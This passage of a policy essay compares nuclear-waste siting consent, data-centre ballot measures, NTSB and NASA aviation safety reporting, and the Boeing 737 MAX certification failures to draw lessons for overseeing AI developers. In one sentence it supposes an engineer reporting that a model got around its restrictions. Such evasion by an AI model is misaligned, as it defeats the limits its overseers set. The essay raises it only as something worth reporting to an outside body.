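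Even a successful AI version of INPO would leave the public without a role in oversight. Genetic engineering shows one way to include the public. Scientists drew up their own safety recommendations for the new research in 1975, and these became the basis of federal guidelines the next year. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then set up a local review board that met in public twice a week and questioned researchers from Harvard and MIT. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, residents called for regular laboratory inspections that went beyond the federal rules. The city council adopted an ordinance in 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

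## Nuclear waste sites, data centres and local consent

Countries that run nuclear reactors usually plan to bury the spent fuel in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock where the fuel stays permanently in sealed canisters. One district receives the waste from electricity the whole country has used, so someone has to decide whether that district may refuse. In the United States, Nevada could object, but Congress could overrule it. Finland and Sweden gave their municipalities a veto.

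### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to find a repository site. By 1986 the government had narrowed the search to Nevada, Texas and Washington state, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca history*. In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only site the department could consider. It was remote and dry, with a deep water table, and many scientists thought it the best candidate. Nevada had no nuclear power station. The 1987 law offered the state $10 million a year before any waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada never accepted.

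President George W. Bush approved the site in February 2002, after 12 years and $6.8 billion of study, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Approves Yucca Nuclear Waste Site* (2002). A month earlier, the federal board that reviews the department's nuclear waste work had called the technical basis for its forecasts "weak to moderate", according to *Yucca Mountain*, a page by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that opposed the project. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the site on 8 April. The House overrode the veto by 306 votes to 117 in May, and the Senate did so by 60 to 39 in July.

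Nevada kept fighting the project in court. It argued that water under the mountain drains towards a farming valley, that the volcanic rock is porous, and that an accident while moving waste there could endanger millions of people. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the government's radiation standard because it covered only 10,000 years, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had advised looking a million years ahead. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and the project had lost its funding by 2012. Donald Trump asked Congress for money three times in his first term without success, then told Nevada in 2020 that he would respect its wishes. The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) puts the cost of research on the site at more than $15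 billion, an estimate Congress's auditors made in 2011.

By September 2025, the delay had also cost the government $12.2 billion in payments to utilities for failing to collect their spent fuel as promised. The waste is stored at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026).

Yucca Mountain is still the only site permitted by law, but Boger (2026) reported in October, in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*, that Nevada Democrats had reintroduced a bill in Congress to change that. In January 2026 the Trump administration invited states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste disposal with fuel production and other nuclear work. It has since signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma,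 Louisiana and Idaho.

### Finland and Sweden

The Nordic searches also began with geologists choosing sites and residents objecting. Protests forced the Swedish waste company, SKB, to stop test drilling in 1985. A year later the Finnish nuclear company TVO picked the municipality of Ikaalinen for its first investigation, but had to abandon it when local resistance grew after the Chernobyl accident. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) traces how both companies then came to treat local support as a condition for choosing a site.

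Finland put the municipal veto into law in 1987. The municipality of Eurajoki already had TVO's reactors, but its council had a written policy against hosting a repository and voted in 1993 to keep it. The council dropped the policy in December 1994. Earlier that year Parliament had banned the export and import of nuclear waste, so Finland needed its own repository and Eurajoki no longer had to fear receiving foreign fuel. Councillors had also heard that TVO might build a few hundred metres away, across the municipal boundary, where the neighbouring municipality would collect the property tax.

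*Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) uses the minutes of 21 meetings to reconstruct the bargaining that followed. Posiva, a waste company owned by Finland's nuclear utilities, leased a mansion that the municipality of Eurajoki was using as an old people's home. It also lent the municipality €6.9 million to build a new home, and the rent on the mansion paid off the loan. The council approved the deal by 20 votes to 7 in May 1999, on condition that Posiva propose no other site. It approved the repository by the same margin in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the project in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

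This negotiated agreement won consent, but the two sides were far from equal. TVO supplied about a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue in the late 1980s. During the talks it appealed against its old property tax bills, which left the municipality facing large refunds. It then offered loans and other payments to cover the loss. The municipality insisted on settling €1.19 million of this compensation before the council voted on the repository. The companies also persuaded the municipality to delete a reference to increased safety risks from its request to the government for a higher tax rate. Researchers could read the minutes only after a court ruling in 2006.

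In Sweden, SKB wrote to every municipality in 1992 to ask for volunteers to host a nuclear waste repository. Only a few remote ones showed interest, so the company turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. Two of these, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, became the finalists. Both said they would refuse unless the one not chosen also received something. In 2009 they agreed with the industry on a development programme worth €160–216 million, with 75% going to the municipality that did not get the repository. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, the same year.

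Swedish municipalities could also draw on the national nuclear waste fund to check SKB's work. Östhammar hired consultants, commissioned a university to review the studies, and ran courses for its representatives on subjects from thermodynamics to environmental ethics. Residents made about 300 comments during a tour with 50 stops. In 2020, 82% of respondents to the municipality's annual poll favoured the repository, according to the British government's news story *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*. That October, the council voted 38 to 7 not to use its veto.

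The scientific argument continued after the vote. MKG, an environmental group that scrutinises the project, objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that the council had voted before the government asked it to, and while experts still disagreed about how long the copper canisters would last. The national government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

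On 22 October 2026, Finland's government gave Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, covering 6,500 tonnes of uranium. Posiva cannot bury any fuel until STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, has made a final inspection, and the company has not given a starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

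### What made the difference

The Nordic projects differ from Yucca Mountain in so many ways that three cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The veto is the obvious candidate because it gave both municipalities something to bargain with and, in Sweden, let municipalities allow investigations without committing themselves. Sweden's veto was less secure than Finland's, since it rested partly on a minister's assurance that the government would not consider overruling it.

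But Nevada stopped its repository without an effective veto, through lawsuits and political pressure. By the time it succeeded, the federal government had spent billions of dollars on a single site and had no alternative ready. A legal veto may therefore affect when a community refuses more than whether it can refuse. An early refusal like Ikaalinen's costs little because the developer can still go somewhere else.

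Experience with reactors better explains which places agreed. SKB invited the whole country and ended up with two municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Posiva concluded in 1999 that people would be less fearful and more willing at its two candidate sites in reactor communities than at the other two. But familiarity is hard to separate from economic dependence. Östhammar has 22,400 inhabitants, and the power station and SKB are two of its largest private employers, according to a presentation by Sjoberg (2024). Familiarity was also not enough on its own, since Eurajoki had hosted reactors for years when its council voted to keep the repository out.

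Trust in the state helped in Finland, where public confidence in the nuclear regulator, STUK, is exceptionally high. Eurajoki left safety questions almost entirely to STUK. Östhammar, in Sweden, checked much more for itself and also agreed, so a community can consent without taking the regulator's word if it has the money to do its own checks. Nevadans had less reason to trust the government, because Congress had dropped the other candidate states before the studies were finished, and a court later found the government's safety standard unlawful.

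Local consent seems to require time, but time alone is not enough. Finland began its search 17 years before Eurajoki's vote, and Östhammar voted 28 years after SKB's letter. Yucca Mountain has been the designated American site for 39 years, but opposition has not faded. The Nordic companies used the time to change their plans in response to refusals, which the 1987 law prevented the Department of Energy from doing.

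### Payment and the suspicion of bribery

A well-known Swiss survey found that offering compensation made people less willing to accept a nearby nuclear waste site, the opposite of what economists would expect. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports that 51% of residents near a proposed site said they would accept it. When they were asked again and told that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, the figure fell to 25%. Some residents were apparently willing to accept the site as a civic duty but not for money.

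A large randomised experiment in Germany found something similar for power lines. Payments to the community made no difference to acceptance, and payments to individuals reduced it. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) suggests that money may displace people's intrinsic motivation to support the project, or alert them to harms they had not considered. Suspecting harm because of a payment can be reasonable, since a developer that offers a lot of money may know something that residents don't.

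Other experimental work on nuclear waste suggests that incentives can help, but all these studies record what people say about hypothetical offers. Real communities have accepted money. The elected councils of Eurajoki and Östhammar asked for it, and much of it took the form of taxes, loans and local investment. Sweden's arrangement is especially hard to call a bribe, because Östhammar took the waste and received the smaller share.

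How the decision is made may matter more than how much is paid. In an earlier survey of people who might live near such facilities, *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) found that respondents cared most about fair procedure and disliked auctions. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan reported a similar pattern for American wind and solar projects. She also warned that most of the research consists of case studies, and that the effect of consulting residents is hard to separate from that of paying landowners. Payment probably works best as part of a bargain that a community can refuse, whereas the offer to Nevada required the state to give up its objection first.

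### Panels that can advise but not decide

Some operators consult local people without giving them a veto. When Southern California Edison began dismantling its San Onofre nuclear plant, it set up a volunteer panel of mostly local elected officials. The panel had no power over the company's decisions. Its chair, David Victor of the University of California, San Diego, told the same workshop that one advantage of this was that members could talk to residents more openly and informally.

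The panel changed some things. It helped bring about real-time public radiation monitoring, and residents' concerns led Edison to study how the industry checks its storage canisters over the long term. Many residents were surprised to learn that the spent fuel was staying at San Onofre, and the panel had to explain that the country had nowhere to send it.

Then a contractor mishandled a canister of spent fuel. Victor said the incident set relations with the community back several steps, and Edison had to overhaul both its communication and its operations. Victor also found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often seemed unsure how to deal with a body with no formal role. The panel could get answers and some improvements, but it lacked the kind of power that had won over Slovic's students, because it could not order the work to stop after a mistake that frightened people.

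At the workshop, John Downer of the University of Bristol criticised the nuclear industry more harshly, saying it tends to see public engagement as a way of gaining agreement.

### Data centres at the ballot box

AI also has a siting problem. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. People everywhere can use the models, but a data centre most affects the people who live near it.

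On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

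These results probably overstate national opposition, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives a broader picture. Of 1,330 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral.

A developer could address these complaints by paying for the extra power supply, limiting its water use and publishing its meter readings. Eurajoki shows that a bargain over local costs and benefits can win a council's vote, but Eurajoki had dealt with TVO for about two decades. AI companies start with much less goodwill. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms,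 Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The figure for the national government was 59%, so federal approval may not reassure people either.

A promise from a distrusted company is worth little unless the town can enforce it. The agreement would need penalties for using more water or power than the company promised, and someone other than the company would have to read the meters. Sweden's example suggests that developers should also pay into a fund that towns use to hire their own engineers before they vote. This would slow construction, which the industry may resist, but developers already lose time in towns that vote against them.

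Refusal also has different consequences in the two industries. The United States needs at least one repository, and while every state refuses, the waste stays near the reactors. A country can spread its data centres over many sites, so a developer that loses one vote can try another town. A single refusal therefore does less harm to the nation, but data centres may become concentrated in places where residents have no vote or badly need the tax revenue.

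### A building can be refused, a model cannot

The people living near a nuclear waste repository or a data centre bear most of its local risks, so it makes sense to ask them first. But the risks of an AI model do not depend on how close someone lives to the computers that run it. Even if a town votes to keep a data centre out, employers there can still use the model to reject job applicants, and a criminal on another continent can use it to attack the town's hospital.

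A town that agrees to host a data centre has not consented to whatever the developer runs inside it. Its residents have no authority to accept a model's risks on behalf of everyone else, and they may know nothing about models the company has yet to train.

Some voters may nevertheless have used the November measures to express a view of AI itself. In the Annenberg survey, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and only 17% expected a positive one. Few Americans have had any other chance to vote on AI. Blocking enough data centres could slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but it would not let voters choose which models developers release or what safeguards those models must have. Those decisions need an authority that covers everyone exposed to the models, informed by public deliberation that reaches beyond one town.

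## Aviation safety reporting and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline passengers have little say over an aircraft's design, just as a town has little say over an AI model. Few passengers could judge the design themselves, so they rely on public bodies to do so. The United States divides aviation safety work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves designs and punishes violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards but cannot punish anyone.

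The three jobs conflict when one agency does them all. An agency that approved a faulty design has a reason to blame the pilot after a crash, and pilots have a reason to hide their mistakes from an agency that can suspend their licences.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard published by the UN's aviation agency, investigators look for the causes of an accident solely to prevent others, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was built takes part. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country that lost citizens may send an expert to visit the site and see the factual evidence.

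When the NTSB opened in 1967, it received its funding and administrative support through the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress ended this arrangement in 1975, according to the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board*. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, as the NTSB (2024) explains in its guidance for companies. These terms do not fully protect members from dismissal. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a month later.

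No agency could employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so the NTSB borrows them through what it calls the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to send technical staff, who report to the NTSB during the investigation. The FAA takes part by law. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties may not send lawyers. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but do not take part in the analysis or help write the final report. They can propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes. The NTSB's five board members then debate the report and vote on it in public, and any of them can publish a dissent.

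The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but they also have the most to lose from the findings. The party system gives them access to the facts and excludes them from drawing the conclusions, though they may still influence which facts the investigators look for. *Safety in the Skies*, by the research institute RAND, recommended that the NTSB strengthen the party process.

An investigation usually ends in safety recommendations, which nobody has to follow. *From Where I Sit*, by the insurer Global Aerospace, reports that the NTSB had made almost 13,500 of them to about 2,500 organisations when it was written. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and the replies, and records whether it considers the response acceptable. Federal agencies must answer within 90 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The FAA can refuse a recommendation, but it must do so publicly and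 in writing.

The NTSB also criticises the FAA. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac river in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path. The FAA might have found it harder to reach that conclusion if it had investigated its own route map.

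### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Babcock & Wilcox later failed to pass on a similar warning before the Three Mile Island accident.

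United had also told the FAA that its crews found the wording of clearances confusing. In AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, says the FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information.

The NTSB recommended a national reporting system, and the FAA opened one in the spring of 1975, but it received no reports in six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces distrust of the FAA partly to the agency's earlier study of near collisions in the air. People who had supplied information for that study believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted some of the data. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

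NASA suited the pilots better because it had no enforcement role, and its researchers in California were already studying human error in flight. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Charles Billings, one of its founders, recorded 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The FAA had strengthened the promise of immunity at the same time, so having NASA receive the reports may not fully explain that number.

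The system is not fully independent, since the FAA pays for most of it. But NASA bars analysts from working for the FAA or an airline, and it destroys the original reports, so the FAA cannot use its funding to pressure NASA into revealing who wrote them.

### One report from the cockpit to the database

Suppose a first officer sets the autopilot to 11,000 feet when the controller said 12,000. The aircraft descends too far before the controller notices, but nobody is hurt. That evening she fills in NASA's form online. She enters her name and contact details in a strip at the top, then describes what happened and why she thinks it did.

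According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They first check for crimes and accidents, which they must pass on, and for hazards that need an urgent warning. One of them may phone the first officer to ask, for example, whether two similar numbers on the chart confused her. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and the public database may list the airport only as "ZZZ".

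The controller may have reported the same event to the FAA, and NASA's promise does not stop the FAA from acting on what it learns elsewhere. The FAA can still find that the first officer broke a rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident and not on purpose.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
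- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof that she filed the report. If the aircraft had collided with another, her report would have gone to the NTSB and the FAA with her name on it.

Under the original immunity, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't written it. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this "blanket immunity", as he called it, because it prevented the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots' groups and others protested, and he settled for a compromise. Under today's rules each person has to file their own report. The system still grew from about 400 reports a month at the start to more than 8,800 a month in 2023, so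 people will evidently report without complete immunity. According to Connell, about 42% of reports involve no violation, which means many people file them with nothing to gain.

### What the reports have achieved

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It now generally gets over 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 53% of the February reports, and controllers and mechanics filed about 3% each.

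NASA has no authority to correct the problems reported to it, but it can alert someone who does. It had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, roughly one for every 280 reports. In the system's first quarter, Billings counted 108 replies to alerts, and in 70 of these cases somebody was taking action. A more recent alert concerned an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors blinded passing pilots. The operator eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints fell.

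The reports also influenced general rules, including the 1981 ban on unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing. When an advisory committee asked in 1979 whether the system had improved safety, pilots and airlines said it had, but most of the FAA's answers were negative. NASA itself says the number of accidents the system has prevented cannot be known.

The number of reports cannot measure safety, because more reports may mean more danger or more willingness to admit mistakes. *ASRS*, NASA's paper defending confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) similarly concluded that data from its own scheme show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

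Flying has become much safer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The FAA credits a joint government-industry programme, new aircraft and new regulations with helping to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

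Over those decades, airlines also replaced older aircraft with more reliable ones, trained crews in better simulators, and installed devices that warn of high ground and nearby aircraft. In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph of the NTSB says he thinks that shared data helped and that companies would not have shared it without protection from enforcement. This is plausible, but nobody has separated the effect of reporting from the effects of other changes.

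Reporting is also no use when nobody acts on it. The NTSB counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport where the Potomac collision happened. The FAA had data on these near misses before the accident, but it did not move the helicopter route.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

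Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and airlines began flying it in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The software measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air with a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

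On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia led the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots, who had never heard of the software, tried to counter it until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same software forced down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 more.

The Lion Air crash in Indonesia also followed a near miss. The same aircraft had behaved the same way the night before, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out important symptoms. Engineers did not find the real fault, and the aircraft flew again in the morning.

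The FAA had approved the design without fully understanding MCAS. Boeing originally planned for the software to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Those engineers relied on documents that described the weaker version.

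Boeing had a commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch from the older 737. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

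Boeing also knew that the software could be dangerous. The House transportation committee's investigative report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which MCAS activated by mistake and a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test.

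Confidential reporting could do little about this, because pilots cannot report a hazard they do not know exists. After Boeing disclosed MCAS following the Lion Air crash, one American captain complained to NASA that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA added the complaint to its public database, but this did not lead to the aircraft being grounded.

### Who grounded the aircraft first

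After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop the tail from moving by itself. In an internal analysis from December 2018, which the House committee later published, the FAA estimated that 15 more fatal crashes were likely over the life of the fleet, or about one every two or three years, if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came three months after the analysis.

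China was the first country to ground the 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for doing so. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

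The FAA defended itself by saying that it follows data and that other countries had acted before they had any. On 11 March, nobody yet knew the cause of the second crash. But the FAA had its own estimate from December, and a second crash of a new type of aircraft within five months was a reason to doubt that its precautions were working. Waiting also risked a third crash, whereas a grounding risked some cancelled flights and could be reversed.

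The delay damaged the FAA's standing abroad. Other countries had usually accepted its judgement of American aircraft, but European and Canadian regulators now insisted on their own reviews. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and the European regulator did so in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

At the National Academies workshop on nuclear power, John Downer argued that people accept flying because of an implicit contract that airliners will crash no more often than regulators promise, and never twice because of the same design fault. The 737 MAX crashes broke the second part of that contract, even though flying overall remained very safe.

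### Delegation in principle and in practice

Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX for the FAA. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer chooses employees who work in a separate unit and act with the FAA's authority (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). They may check a new design against the rules or confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design. The FAA remains responsible for both.

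By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules, according to the inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's unit for delegated work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Defenders of delegation usually argue that the regulator lacks the people and expertise to do without it. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A company's engineers know a new aircraft better than any visiting official. The FAA had also relied on industry employees in some form for decades, while accident rates fell.

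Judging the MCAS software did not take rare expertise. Any FAA engineer could have asked why a system that moved the tail 2.5 degrees at a time relied on one sensor. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated the work to Boeing without keeping track of which parts had become dangerous.

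The Boeing employees who were supposed to protect the public interest also answered to Boeing. In a 2016 internal company survey quoted by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under an earlier version of the system, the FAA itself appointed industry engineers and dealt with them directly. The newer system let the company choose and manage them, which made it easier for managers to influence the engineers' work and harder for the engineers to raise concerns with the FAA.

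Delegation is therefore defensible for routine work, as long as the regulator itself decides what counts as routine. The regulator also has to find out when a design changes, and the company employees who act for the regulator must be able to contact it without their managers' permission.

### Reforms up to 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, lets the FAA approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and bars managers from interfering with those employees. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.

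The FAA now does more of the certification work itself. When it certified the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The new law significantly prolonged certification, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

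The FAA then certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is the first airliner certified under all the requirements of the 2020 law. It also has a better system for handling false sensor readings. Airlines must bring existing 737 MAX aircraft up to a similar standard by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Until then, they fly with the 2020 software fix, which compares readings from both sensors and limits how far MCAS can push the nose down.

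The FAA also took back the final check on each finished 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019. Its inspectors were still doing that check in January 2024, when a door-sized panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 in mid-air because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the accident shows that moving the final check from the company to the regulator is not enough to prevent such failures. The NTSB listed the FAA's weak enforcement among the contributing factors. After the accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX and tightened its supervision of Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

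The FAA tested whether to return the final check to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors signed off some new aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said at the start that this would also free its staff to watch earlier stages of production. After eight months the two groups had found similar levels of quality, and Boeing regained full authority for the final check on 20 July 2026.

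The comparison gave the FAA a better basis for restoring trust than a promise would have. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may be less careful now that the comparison has stopped. The trial also covered only finished aircraft, so it could not have revealed a design fault like MCAS, which was present in every 737 MAX.

### Whether these methods would become ritual in AI companies

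Aviation's safety methods may work because engineers understand aircraft. A pilot's checklist works because people know which forgotten steps cause crashes. Nobody knows the equivalent steps for training a frontier model, so an AI company that adopted checklists might fill them with steps that are easy to complete but have little to do with the danger.

Such a ritual could do more harm than good. Staff who find a rule pointless start to skip it, and when nothing goes wrong they come to see skipping it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studied how NASA came to accept damage to the seals on its space shuttle until one failed and killed seven astronauts. An AI company could come to accept skipped rules in the same way while its paperwork reassured the public.

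Downer's account of aviation strengthens this objection. He argues that airliners became reliable because thousands of them flew for decades, engineers investigated every failure, and manufacturers changed the basic design so little that a lesson from one aircraft applied to the next. He does not credit regulators with learning to predict failures from tests and models. AI models change too fast for lessons to build up in the same way.

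But if aviation learned mostly from failures, reporting and investigation came before a mature theory and helped to build it. The United crew who nearly hit the mountain in 1974 did not need a theory of human error to report that a clearance had confused them. An AI engineer can likewise report that a model got around its restrictions, or that a manager cut a safety test short, without knowing how the model works inside. Investigators can establish who knew what and when, which is why proposals for an AI investigation board are usually based on the NTSB.

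The reply works less well for certification, which depends on knowing in advance what to test. Kierans and colleagues recommend the standards for aviation software as a model for AI because they require companies to document each stage of development and let outsiders check it. They cite research by Rismani and colleagues showing that hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices find dangers in machine-learning systems, but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Such documents can miss a danger in the specification itself, as with MCAS, which did what its dangerous specification required. Kierans and colleagues also warn against documentation that produces only superficial compliance.

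Learning from failure also requires failures that people survive. Downer estimates that the nuclear industry would have to learn from hundreds of disasters to make reactors as reliable as airliners. Most lessons about the worst harms AI might cause would have to come from near misses instead.

The reporting system is the part of aviation safety that AI developers could adopt most easily, but it would have to protect people from different risks. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. An AI engineer needs no licence and is more likely to fear being dismissed or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A regulator's promise of immunity would not prevent either, so the law would have to stop employers from dismissing or suing engineers who report problems.

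The engineer would also need somewhere outside the company to report. According to NASA's paper on confidential reporting, a company running its own scheme may suppress findings that embarrass it or help its competitors, and other companies never learn from them. Many airlines run such schemes and also pass the reports on to NASA. AI developers could likewise run their own schemes and pass reports on to a body that has technical staff and no power to punish, as long as another agency has the power to act on its warnings.

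## Medicines, vaccines and the disclosure of harm

Harm from a medicine is harder to see than an air crash, after which investigators know at once that something went wrong and which aircraft to examine. If a painkiller raises the risk of heart attacks, each doctor sees only heart attacks in patients who might have had them anyway. Regulators therefore make companies compare patients who take a new drug with similar patients who do not, and regulators keep looking for rarer harms once the drug is on sale.

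### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. Under a 1938 law, companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Reports of nerve damage worried Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, and, as Global Health NOW recounts, she kept asking for more data. The company dropped its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late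 1961.

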